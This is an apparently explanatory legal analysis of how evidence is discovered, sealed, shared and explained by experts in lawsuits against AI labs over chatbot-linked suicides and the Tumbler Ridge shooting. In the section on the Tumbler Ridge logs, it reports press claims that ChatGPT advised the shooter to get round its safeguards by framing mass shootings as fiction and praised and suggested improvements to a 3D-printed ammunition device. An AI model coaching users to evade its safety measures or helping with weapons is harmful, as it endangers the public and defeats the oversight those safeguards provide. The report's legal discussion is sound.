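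California law gives OpenAI somewhat more room to refuse in the San Francisco suits. The state's evidence code lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless doing so would conceal a fraud or cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), an appeals court set out how a judge should decide. Once the company proves that it has a trade secret, the plaintiffs must show why they need it to prove a particular part of their claim. If they succeed, the company must explain why a protective order would not be enough. The plaintiffs, who were suing over a failed tyre, wanted the formula for its rubber and lost because their expert had not adequately explained why he needed it. A family that wants the threshold of a self-harm filter should therefore attach an expert's statement of what the threshold would prove.

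### The terms of a protective order

Lawyers rarely write a protective order from scratch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a form the two sides can adapt and ask the judge to sign. It has labels for two levels of secrecy and an optional third for source code. Orders in the copyright suits brought by authors use the same three labels.

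| Label | What a lab might put there | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Ordinary test reports, messages about a launch | The plaintiffs, their lawyers and experts, and the court |
| Highly confidential, attorneys' eyes only | Plans for unreleased models, ways around the filters | Outside lawyers, approved experts and the court, but not the plaintiffs |
| Highly confidential, source code | Code, and sometimes training data | Much the same people, but only in a secure room |

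The lab chooses the confidentiality label when it hands over a document. The model protective order forbids indiscriminate labelling, and if the plaintiffs challenge a label, the lab must persuade the judge that it is justified.

The lawyers-only label makes most sense in suits between competitors, such as two search engine companies, whose managers should not read each other's plans. In a death case, the same label could stop a mother from reading the memo that explains why a chatbot answered her son as it did, and she might have to decide on a settlement offer without knowing what the memo says. Her lawyers should ask for a term in the protective order that lets the family read anything about their own relative's account.

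**Secure rooms.** Under the model order, reviewers read source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room, often at the office of the lab's lawyers. They can't copy the code onto a device, but they can ask for printed copies of the limited portions they need for court papers, expert reports or depositions. OpenAI and the authors suing it in California agreed to similar terms for training data, including a computer cut off from all other networks, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The authors who sued Anthropic agreed to inspect its training data at its San Francisco offices or at a secure location chosen by Anthropic.

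These rooms were designed for reading, so an expert who wants to search a terabyte of text or compare two versions of a filter needs software on the isolated computer. The lab may take weeks to approve it. Before signing the order, plaintiffs should list the programs they need.

Before showing highly confidential material to an expert, the plaintiffs must give the lab the expert's name, CV, employer and recent clients. The lab then has a short time to object. From this notice, the lab also learns whom the plaintiffs are consulting, including people who may never testify. The form excludes anyone who works for a party's competitor, a serious restriction in a field where independent experts are scarce.

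An optional clause in a protective order bars anyone who has seen the other side's highly confidential technical material from helping to draft patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. A lab might ask for a wider ban that covers any work for a competing developer. That would be easy for a retired engineer serving as an expert to accept, but probably not for a young researcher. A judge could reasonably limit the ban to work on the subject of the documents the expert read.

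**Use in other cases.** The usual order also lets the plaintiffs use the material only for the present lawsuit. In the music publishers' copyright suit, Anthropic (2025) complained that the publishers thought they could use its confidential documents to prepare a separate suit, as long as the new complaint did not "specifically disclose or rely on" them. Anthropic argued that this would let the publishers' lawyers search a confidential list of songs for new clients, or use deposition testimony to develop a case against another company. The usual wording favours Anthropic, because a lawyer who consults the first case's confidential papers while drafting a second complaint is using them for a second case. But a judge can hardly police what a lawyer remembers, so plaintiffs who expect related suits should ask for express permission to share the material.

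A standard form may also be unsuitable for a case about a dangerous product. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Model Confidentiality Order* begins with the parties stating that the litigation "does not present any public health or safety concerns". A family alleging that a chatbot encourages suicide could not honestly sign that. The form does not govern the San Francisco suits, but lawyers in those suits could cite it to argue for narrower secrecy than a patent case would need.

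### When one side files the evidence in court

A protective order does not determine what the public may see. The *Stipulated Protective Order* form from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California states that signing it does not entitle the parties to file anything under seal. They have to ask the court separately to seal a document, and the test depends on why they are filing it.

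In federal courts in the western states, a company needs "good cause" to seal papers attached to an ordinary discovery motion, but "compelling reasons" to seal papers attached to a motion that is more than loosely connected to the merits. The stricter test comes from *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006) and *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016). *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the authors' case against Anthropic, sets out both tests because the papers ranged from discovery disputes to the central question of fair use.

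Suppose a lab's testers write a memo about the model's failures with suicidal users, and a family sues the lab. While the lawyers have only exchanged the memo with each other, the public has no right to see it. If the family attaches it to a motion for more test records, the lab can have it sealed by showing good cause. If the family uses it to oppose summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial, the lab needs compelling reasons to have it sealed. If the jury sees the memo, it will almost certainly become public.

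Under *Kamakana*, the chance that a document will embarrass a company or expose it to more lawsuits is also not, on its own, a compelling reason to seal it. Meta ran into this limit in *Kadrey* when it asked to black out large parts of the briefs about a new version of the authors' complaint. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the request "preposterous" in *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025) and found nothing in the briefs that deserved sealing, with one possible exception. He thought Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect information that a competitor could use.

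Judges are more receptive to narrow requests. In *Order on Sealing Requests*, Judge Chhabria (2025) let the parties at the summary judgment stage redact the names of companies that Meta was working or negotiating with, but not what Meta had spent on generative AI or the revenue it expected. He also let them redact who had made certain licensing deals, but not what the deals involved. In *Order re Motion to Seal* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), Judge Hixson sealed four exhibits in full and made a fifth public. He refused to seal all of another exhibit but offered to consider sealing parts of it.

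New York's federal courts apply a different test, with a weaker presumption of public access to discovery papers. In a sealing dispute between Anthropic and the music publishers, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen (2025) described how a judge there had sealed papers in the *New York Times* case because of this "low presumption", the parties' own confidentiality labels, and companies' normal practice of keeping such information secret. But a label does not guarantee secrecy even in New York. Six months later Judge Wang refused to seal filings about preserving ChatGPT logs, although OpenAI said they contained "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

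In the San Francisco suits, California's court rules will allow Judge Schulman to seal a record only after finding that an overriding interest outweighs public access, that disclosure would probably harm that interest, and that no less restrictive measure would protect it. Those rules do not cover papers filed for discovery motions, so the families' arguments over test records could remain largely hidden until one side relies on the records at summary judgment or trial.

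Outsiders can ask a judge to unseal a file even when neither party wants to. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. A New York University law clinic with no part in the case asked for the sealed portions of the record, and neither Walters nor OpenAI opposed the request. The judge granted it because nobody had shown that harm to any person's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest (Cason, 2025). Newspapers could make a similar request in the chatbot death suits.

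### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

On 3 December 2026, Judge Corley refused a request from OpenAI and Altman to keep all the chat logs of the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, under seal. The Canadian Press reports that she found they had not "met their burden" of showing specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the history of public access to court records and the policies favouring it.

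OpenAI cited the continuing investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Corley replied that neither the RCMP nor the British Columbia government had asked for sealing, and that the province, one of the plaintiffs, opposed it. An investigation can justify secrecy if publication would, for example, warn a suspect or influence a witness, but the police are best placed to explain that risk and had not done so.

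Corley also rejected the company's argument from British Columbia's privacy law, calling it a "vague reference" and noting that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest in the more than a month that the sealing motions had been pending. By then, OpenAI was also fighting the province's privacy commissioner, who had ordered it to produce documents about the shooting, as The Canadian Press reported in October.

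OpenAI's third argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, the federal law that limits disclosure of people's messages. Courts have mostly held that a civil subpoena does not override the Act. If it covered ChatGPT, labs could use it in other cases to resist producing the conversations of any user who was not suing and had not consented, including a killer. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies.

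That finding leaves open whether the Act could protect chatbot logs in another case. A lab could try again with a fuller argument, perhaps that it stores conversations on its users' behalf. Other judges need not follow Corley, but plaintiffs who want a third person's logs now have a decision to cite.

She thought a "blanket" request was particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles that autumn. The first reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The second, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot had called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and suggested improvements. Sealing the logs could not have made those passages secret again and would have stopped readers from checking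 them against the full conversations.

Corley allowed limited redactions to conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The plaintiffs, not OpenAI, had requested these redactions. She gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing those conversations. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. The user had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, and the chatbot's alleged responses to her requests for violent sexualized fantasies were central to the case.

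Corley scheduled the remaining logs for release on 8 December. As of 6 December they were still under seal, so nobody outside the case could compare the full record with the press reports.

### How evidence moves from one case to another

Documents from one lawsuit are often useful in another, even when the cases have little in common. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. A journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came to light in that suit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of the journal to the newspapers and authors suing it over copyright, Bloomberg Law reports.

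In May the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the depositions that Brockman, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given in the Musk case. She said the testimony was relevant to how OpenAI had turned its technology into a business, and that the plaintiffs could use it as "prior inconsistent statements" if the same witnesses later said something different (MLex, *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*, 2026).

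The families suing over the deaths could use her reasoning. Suppose an executive testified in the Musk case that commercial pressure had never shortened a safety test, and then told the San Francisco court that the company had rushed a launch. The families' lawyers could read the earlier answer to the jury. But they would first need some reason to think the deposition discussed safety testing.

In February 2025, OpenAI asked for discovery from the authors' suit against Meta, including written answers and expert material, arguing that the two cases were similar. Judge Illman refused because the "broad swath of information" was disproportionate to OpenAI's needs, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025). Wang's plaintiffs, by contrast, had asked for the transcripts of three named witnesses and could say what each would help them prove.

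Sharing is simplest when related cases have the same judge. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the book authors the same 20 million logs it had to produce to the newspapers, as OpenAI noted in its December 2025 objection. When the cases are in different courts, a plaintiff can request the documents directly from the lab. If a protective order prevents that, the plaintiff can ask the judge who issued it to change it. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the federal appeals court for the western states strongly favoured such changes where the documents are relevant to the second case. The judge in the second case still decides whether the plaintiff may have the documents.

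A plaintiff may obtain another user's records this way and still be unable to show them to a jury. If the Tumbler Ridge logs become public, the widow in the Florida State University suit can read them without permission. To use them at trial, she would have to show that the two gunmen's conversations were similar enough for one to be evidence about the other.

### Who benefits from secrecy?

Keeping evidence secret can prevent harms other than damage to a company's reputation. People can copy a successful attack on a chatbot's filters from a published transcript. A chat log may name classmates, relatives or a therapist who never agreed to appear in a court file. And without paying for any tests, a competitor could learn a good deal about how to build a filter from a lab's internal results.

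Protective orders also make discovery faster. Without one, a lab would dispute each document because any of them might appear in a newspaper. A plaintiff with a dying witness or little money might prefer to get the records now and argue later about whether to make them public.

Most of these interests justify hiding only particular details of a record. Corley could keep the weapons advice out of public view and release the rest. A lab can replace a classmate's name with a label. The privacy argument is weakest while only lawyers and experts can read the material. That is partly why it failed against Wang's order for the 20 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The protective order no longer helps once a log is public, so a judge has to check what remains in the log much more carefully before releasing it.

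The main argument for openness is that other people may still be using the product. In the 1990s, Firestone settled lawsuits over tyres that came apart, and confidentiality terms kept much of the evidence from drivers and regulators. The company recalled about 6.5 million tyres in August 2000, after dozens of deaths. A chatbot's maker can change it much faster than a driver can replace a tyre, but until the maker fixes a fault, parents who don't know about it can't consider it when deciding whether their child should use the chatbot.

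Secrecy also makes every new plaintiff pay for the same discovery. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 30 suits over harm to or by chatbot users before a new group of Tumbler Ridge complaints in September. Suppose a lab's lawyers charge $2 million to review its safety records for one case. Separate reviews for plaintiffs in 12 courts would cost $24 million, while giving the other 11 copies of the records produced in the first case would cost almost nothing. Sharing would save the lab money too, but the lab might prefer to pay for repeated reviews if they discouraged people from suing.

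A protective order with a sharing clause would deal with the cost without making anything public, because lawyers in related suits could read the documents if they signed the same undertaking. But it would not warn users, which is a good reason for judges to apply the sealing tests strictly once someone files the documents.

### How a settlement keeps findings private

If a case settles before anyone files the important documents, the public may never learn what they contain. Under the usual protective order, the plaintiffs must return or destroy the lab's confidential material within about 60 days of the end of the case, though their lawyers may keep a file copy of court papers and their own work. The settlement is normally a private contract that often forbids the plaintiffs to discuss its terms and may also forbid them to discuss what they learned.

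A family may have good reasons to agree to confidentiality. The lab may pay more for silence, and some parents do not want strangers to read their child's last conversations. Their lawyer has to follow their wishes, even if publication would help other families. When Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits, they did not announce the terms.

A confidential settlement cannot withdraw documents that are already public, or stop a witness from answering a subpoena in another case. The next family to sue can request the same test records from the lab, which still has them. Ethics rules also forbid a lab from making a plaintiff's lawyer promise never to sue it again, so a lawyer who settles one case may bring another with a good idea of what to ask for.

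A judge must approve class action settlements and most settlements of a child's own claim, which would include those of injured pupils from Tumbler Ridge. The court file may then reveal the broad terms, but approval does not require the lab to publish its internal records. State attorneys general have less reason than a family to accept a secret settlement, because their voters will want to know what the company agreed to change.

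Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 goes further. It forbids judges to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard" and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The definition covers products that have caused injury and are likely to do so again. OpenAI would probably argue that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, as it does in its defence against strict liability, and that ChatGPT's conversations are too varied to count as one hazard. The state could answer that the Act also covers procedures and other "instrumentalities". The state is suing OpenAI in a Florida court, so a judge there may have to decide.

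California's limits on secret settlements mostly concern sexual misconduct and the abuse of elderly people, so OpenAI could probably settle many of the 33 coordinated suits on confidential terms. To limit how much evidence those settlements would keep from the public, the families' lawyers could file the most important test records with a motion on the merits before they negotiate. OpenAI would then have to give the judge an overriding reason to keep each record sealed.

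## Who explains the evidence to the judge and jury?

Each side's paid experts do most of the explaining. A judge can also appoint neutral people to manage discovery, study a technical question or teach the judge the subject, but few judges do. A family suing an AI lab therefore has to find its own expert. That expert must understand language models, have no disqualifying ties to the lab, and use methods reliable enough for the judge to let the jury hear the results.

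### The people a court can use

| Person | Who chooses | Who pays | What they may decide | Can the parties question them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's expert | One side | That side | Nothing; the jury may reject the expert's opinion | Yes, before and during the trial |
| Special master (Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure) | The judge, after hearing both sides | The parties, in shares the judge sets | Discovery disputes and other assigned tasks, subject to the judge's review | Not usually; they argue before the master and can object to the judge |
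| Court-appointed expert (Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence) | The judge, who may ask both sides for names | In most civil cases the parties, in shares the judge sets | Nothing; the expert reports findings and may testify | Yes, before and during the trial |
| Technical adviser | The judge | Usually the parties | Nothing; the adviser explains the technology to the judge | Usually not |
| California discovery referee | The parties if they agree, otherwise the judge from their nominees | The parties, with protection for those who cannot afford it | Recommends rulings on discovery, which the judge may reject | Not usually; they argue before the referee and can object to the judge |

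A special master is most useful when a dispute requires spending days with a lab's engineers, which a judge with hundreds of other cases cannot do. Unless the parties consent, a federal judge may appoint a special master for discovery only if no available judge can handle the disputes effectively and on time. The judge must also consider whether the cost is fair to the parties. California judges must make findings about the parties' ability to pay before sending discovery disputes to a referee, which matters if a bereaved family is in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

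Technical advisers may talk to the judge in private, which can be unfair to the parties. If an adviser wrongly tells the judge that an old version of a model cannot be run again, the plaintiff may never learn why she lost her motion. In *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002), a federal appeals court called for safeguards: the judge should define the adviser's duties, let the parties object to the choice of adviser, and forbid the adviser to supply evidence. A plaintiff should also ask the judge to have the adviser put any technical explanation in writing.

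### Appointments in software cases

In *Waymo v. Uber*, a 2017 suit over self-driving car secrets, Judge William Alsup appointed a San Francisco lawyer, John Cooper, as special master for discovery. Shortly before the trial, Alsup learned of a letter in which a former Uber employee's lawyer had accused the company of stealing secrets and hiding its messages. Cooper examined how Uber had handled the letter and concluded that Uber should have given it to Waymo.

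Another special master, Daniel Garrie, handled discovery in the federal privacy litigation against Facebook that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2022 he asked two Facebook engineers where the company kept users' data, and they told him that no single person could answer that. Similar questioning might have helped in the copyright suits against OpenAI, where the company's corporate representative could not answer basic questions about its filter. Judge Corley, who is presiding over the Tumbler Ridge suits, worked on discovery in both the Waymo and Facebook cases as a magistrate judge.

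Judges have also appointed neutral experts in software cases. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a copyright case decided on appeal in 1992, Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped the judge compare the two programs. Alsup appointed an economist, James Kearl, to estimate damages in *Oracle v. Google*. Oracle later tried to remove Kearl because he had worked as an expert for Samsung, which sells phones that run Google's software. Alsup refused, but the dispute shows how hard it is to find a neutral expert in an industry with a few large companies.

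The filter used by the music-sharing service Napster is a closer comparison for a chatbot's safety filter. Judge Marilyn Patel had a technical adviser help her assess whether it was blocking copyrighted songs. In 2002 a federal appeals court approved this arrangement because Patel had made the decisions herself.

Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, 86 of 431 federal trial judges (20%) said they had appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so only once. The survey is old, but the main obstacles remain. Judges learn late that they need help, and they have to make the parties pay for an expert neither side chose.

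Press coverage of the San Francisco suits against OpenAI had mentioned no referee or court-appointed expert by early December 2026, though the court's file may show one. A neutral expert would be unusually useful in these suits because many families need the same tests on the same few versions of ChatGPT. In the 1990s, the judge coordinating the federal breast implant suits appointed four scientists to review the evidence on whether the implants caused disease. The lawyers questioned them on video, so juries in different cases could watch the same testimony.

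A neutral, court-appointed expert in the chatbot suits could replay an agreed set of conversations on the old model. But jurors may treat that expert's opinion as decisive. If the expert chooses a poor definition of a harmful answer, every family would have to convince jurors that it is wrong. The parties should therefore agree on the definition before the tests begin and keep the right to hire their own experts.

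### What an expert must show before testifying

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies in the federal suits. The side offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

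The phrase "more likely than not" entered the rule in 2023. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had treated these requirements as questions about how much weight the testimony deserved, which juries decide. The amendment confirmed that the judge must first decide whether the testimony meets the requirements.

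In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges five questions to consider about a scientific method:

- Can anyone test it, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, and has anyone published it?
- How often is it wrong?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

An expert can fail on one of these and still testify. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about an engineer's opinion on a burst tyre, the Supreme Court applied the same approach to technical experts and let judges choose the questions that fit the subject.

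California's courts use a different test, from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). The expert in that case had estimated that a small dental implant company lost as much as $1.2 billion in profits. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) explains that under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an opinion if it rests on material that experts do not reasonably use, if that material does not support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge may not choose between competing experts, because that is the jury's job.

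The *Sargon* test is probably easier to pass than Rule 702 as amended, since it is meant to keep out "clearly invalid and unreliable" opinions. The same expert might therefore be allowed to testify for a family in San Francisco's state court but not for a Tumbler Ridge family in the city's federal court.

In California, a party using a new scientific technique must also show that scientists in the relevant field generally accept it, under *People v. Kelly* (1976). A psychiatrist's opinion would not normally face this test, but testimony that suppressing a pattern inside a model changed its answers might. Researchers still disagree about which patterns to study.

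### An evaluation that an expert runs for the case

Suppose a family's expert sends 1,000 test messages, written to imitate a distressed teenager, to the version of the chatbot their son used. Two psychologists mark each answer as harmful or acceptable, and the expert reports that the chatbot gave harmful advice in 30% of the answers.

To show that the method has been tested, the expert can give the psychologists some answers that other specialists have already agreed how to classify. The expert should also run the same messages through a chatbot known to respond safely. If the psychologists mark 30% of its answers as harmful too, their definition is too broad.

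Simple agreement between the two psychologists is a poor measure of reliability. In a trial set of 200 answers, imagine that each marks 20 as harmful, but they choose the same answer only 10 times. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%, although they disagree about most of the answers that either of them marked. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares their agreement with the agreement that would occur by chance:

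kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each marked 10% of answers at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. An expert who reports only the 90% agreement will have trouble defending it under cross-examination.

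The lab can repeat the test if the expert keeps the messages, answers, settings and grading instructions. In federal court, the expert's report must disclose the facts and data the expert considered. But the model's answers vary, so the lab's result will differ somewhat even if both tests are sound. If each side runs one message 200 times and the true rate of harmful answers is 30%, the two results could differ by 9 percentage points by chance. If the expert found 30%, a lab result of 24% would not refute that, but 15% would suggest that the two sides had tested different things.

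Federal discovery rules make selective reporting harder to detect. Plaintiffs can hire a consultant who will not testify, and the lab can usually get the consultant's findings only in exceptional circumstances. The consultant could try 20 sets of messages on the model and pass only the most damaging set to the expert who will testify. The lab's lawyer should ask the expert who wrote the messages and whether the expert knows of any others. The expert can answer these questions much more convincingly if they wrote down the test plan before seeing any results.

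A test designed for one lawsuit will seldom have been peer reviewed, and specialists have no single accepted standard for testing how chatbots handle suicide. The family's best response is to use the lab's own methods. A lab that relies on model-graded tests to approve releases will find it awkward to call such tests worthless. It can still argue that it uses them to compare two versions of a model, where an error that affects both equally matters less, and not to estimate how often real users receive harmful advice.

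The test would not show that the advice caused the son's death, so the family would probably need a psychiatrist as well.

### Judge Kuhl's ruling on the social media experts

The closest large-scale example of these rules in use is an 87-page ruling that Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court issued in September 2025. Young people and their parents are suing Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over mental health problems they blame on social media. The companies tried to exclude all 11 of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, meaning whether social media can cause such harm at all. Whether it harmed a particular child is a separate question for other experts and the jury.

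Judge Kuhl allowed ten of the plaintiffs' 11 experts to testify in the social media addiction cases. She excluded a Danish clinical psychologist who had done no research and described no method for reaching her opinions, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025). Experience treating patients was not enough to support an opinion about the effects of social media on young people generally.

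The companies mainly objected that the experts had not separated the effects of design features, such as endless scrolling, from the effects of other users' posts. A federal law, Section 230, generally protects the companies from liability for those posts. Kuhl answered that an expert on general causation has to show only that the design can cause harm and need not rule out harm from the posts. She compared the jury's task to deciding how much of a dismissed employee's depression came from losing her job and how much from her divorce. In a chatbot case, the company's product writes the words, so experts may have less need to separate the design from the content.

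Kuhl relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a suit over a railway worker who developed lymphoma after breathing diesel exhaust. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed the decision. It reasoned that an expert can draw a conclusion from several kinds of evidence even if no published study has reached it, because otherwise the first victims of a new hazard could never get to trial.

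The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which an expert relied on one study to blame a diabetes drug for heart failure. The researchers who ran the study had warned that the finding might be due to chance, and the expert had ignored other human studies that found no link. The trial court excluded his testimony, and the appeals court upheld that decision.

Families suing over chatbots will want to cite *Garner*, because research on chatbots and suicide is much younger than research on social media. OpenAI will cite *Onglyza* if the families' experts depend heavily on one study. The experts in Los Angeles had a large literature to draw on. Gary Goldfield, for example, reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. He then applied the nine Bradford Hill factors, which epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation reflects cause and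 effect. The factors include the strength of the link, its consistency across studies and whether the exposure came first.

Kuhl left many criticisms of the experts for cross-examination. One was that Goldfield had not done a Bradford Hill analysis since graduate school. The companies also accused another expert, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, of plagiarism in her report. She attributed the missing quotation marks and citation to a drafting mistake. Kuhl did not exclude either expert on these grounds, but a lawyer could use both criticisms effectively at trial.

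Kuhl was stricter about testimony on what the companies knew and intended. She barred Goldfield from saying that they "knew or should have known" of the risks, and Bagot from giving an opinion on their intentions, because neither had special expertise in those questions. *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg, 2025) reports that the ban on discussing intent covered all the experts. But Goldfield could tell the jury that internal company documents were consistent with his scientific conclusions.

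Under this approach, an expert in a chatbot case could explain what a red-team report measured and whether its results fit the published research. The family's lawyers would have to persuade the jury that an executive understood the report and released the model anyway. They could use emails and the executive's testimony.

The part of the ruling most useful for AI cases concerns Arturo Béjar, a former engineer who led safety work at Meta. The plaintiffs offered him both as a witness to what he had seen at the company and as an expert on its safety systems. He had no medical training and had written no expert report. After leaving Meta in 2021, he tested whether Instagram's safety features worked as the company said. Meta objected that his tests could not measure any effect on mental health.

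Kuhl agreed that Béjar could not testify as an expert that social media causes depression or other illnesses. But she accepted his tests as ordinary industry practice, even though no academic literature supported them. By the same reasoning, a former red-teamer could tell a jury that a chatbot's suicide safeguards were easy to get around, and a psychiatrist could explain what that might do to a vulnerable user.

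The ruling is weaker support than it appears because Meta had not challenged Béjar's opinion that the safety features were ineffective, so Kuhl did not have to decide a full dispute over his method. Her decision also does not bind other trial judges, including Judge Schulman in San Francisco, though it applies the same state law he will use.

### AI output that no expert explains

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover an employee who runs a program and reads out the answer without knowing how the program works. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, an example from an article by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the article's summary.

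Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. A party offering AI output without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the output would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The committee's May 2026 revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

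If a lab's manager testified in a chatbot case that an automated classifier had found harmful answers in only 0.01% of conversations, Rule 707 would apply, and the lab would need evidence that the classifier worked. A judge following the committee's draft note would ask whether anyone had validated the classifier in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and whether the other side could reproduce the result.

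The rule could also make it harder for a family to use a red-team report. If a language model graded the answers in the report, the report contains AI output, and a family offering it to prove how often the chatbot failed might have to show that the grading model was accurate. The family would have less trouble if they offered it only to prove what the lab knew.

Rule 707 would not affect the harmful conversation itself, because a family offers the chatbot's messages to show what their son read, not as an expert's opinion on whether the advice was true.

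Bellin prefers to extend the hearsay rule to AI, so that witnesses generally could not repeat in court what a chatbot told them. This would not keep out the son's conversation either, since hearsay covers only statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. But the rule could apply if a lawyer later asked the chatbot why it gave the advice and offered its explanation as fact. The mismatch between models' answers and actions in the UK AISI replays is a reason to distrust such an explanation under any rule.

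Some critics object to the link to Rule 702. In a statement for a January hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), one witness argued that judges should not have to apply the vocabulary of human experts to models and algorithms, and that the committee should write standards for machines. Furman's report responds that separate standards would subject the same AI evidence to different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

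The proposal has moved slowly:

- In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.
- The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the original term "machine-generated" was too broad, so the revised text refers to "artificial intelligence".
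- On 7 May 2026 the committee decided against publishing the revised draft for comment and chose to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.
- The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. LCJ, or Lawyers for Civil Justice, represents companies and defence lawyers.

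Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if officials adopted Rule 707, it would not govern the San Francisco suits, because California has its own evidence code. A federal judge can already use the draft note's questions when an expert relies on an AI grader.

### Finding an expert the lab does not employ

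The people who know most about testing chatbots often work for the companies that make them. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles quoted Meta as once estimating that "fewer than 10 people in the world" had Béjar's qualifications, most of them retired or employed by competitors. Meta wrote this in praise of Béjar, but the same scarcity makes it hard for plaintiffs to find an expert witness. More people than that can run a basic chatbot evaluation, but far fewer have run one inside a large lab and seen how managers used the results.

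Former employees may still own shares in the lab or have signed confidentiality agreements. These agreements generally cannot stop someone from answering a subpoena truthfully, but they may discourage former employees from voluntarily advising a family. A judge can also disqualify an expert who learned relevant secrets from the opposing side in a confidential relationship. The family might do better to have a former red-teamer testify about past events as an ordinary witness and hire an outsider to run new tests.

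Academic and nonprofit researchers can have conflicts too. Some receive grants or free computing credits from labs. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to test its next model has a reason to refuse to testify against the lab. The family's expert may be biased for other reasons, such as campaigning publicly against the company or earning a lot from plaintiffs' lawyers. Judges usually leave these conflicts to cross-examination, so each side should check for them before choosing an expert.

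Cen and colleagues warn that courts sometimes accept a developer's own evidence when independent experts are scarce. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused a murder defendant access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Much of the evidence for the program's reliability came from its creator, who had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution. The defence expert's declaration showed that she understood the program's general method, and the court thought this weakened her claim to need the code.

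An expert asking for access to a chatbot should avoid that mistake. A declaration that only shows the expert's knowledge may persuade the judge that the published papers are enough, so it should also name what the papers leave out and explain how the missing details could change the expert's conclusion.

When a test only sends messages to a model, computing may cost much less than people's time. Suppose an expert replays a conversation of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) 2,000 times, at $5 per million tokens. The computing costs $1,000. If two psychologists each spend three minutes on every final answer and each charge $400 an hour, grading costs $80,000. Studying a model's internal workings requires more computing and specialist engineers, so the balance could be different for that work.

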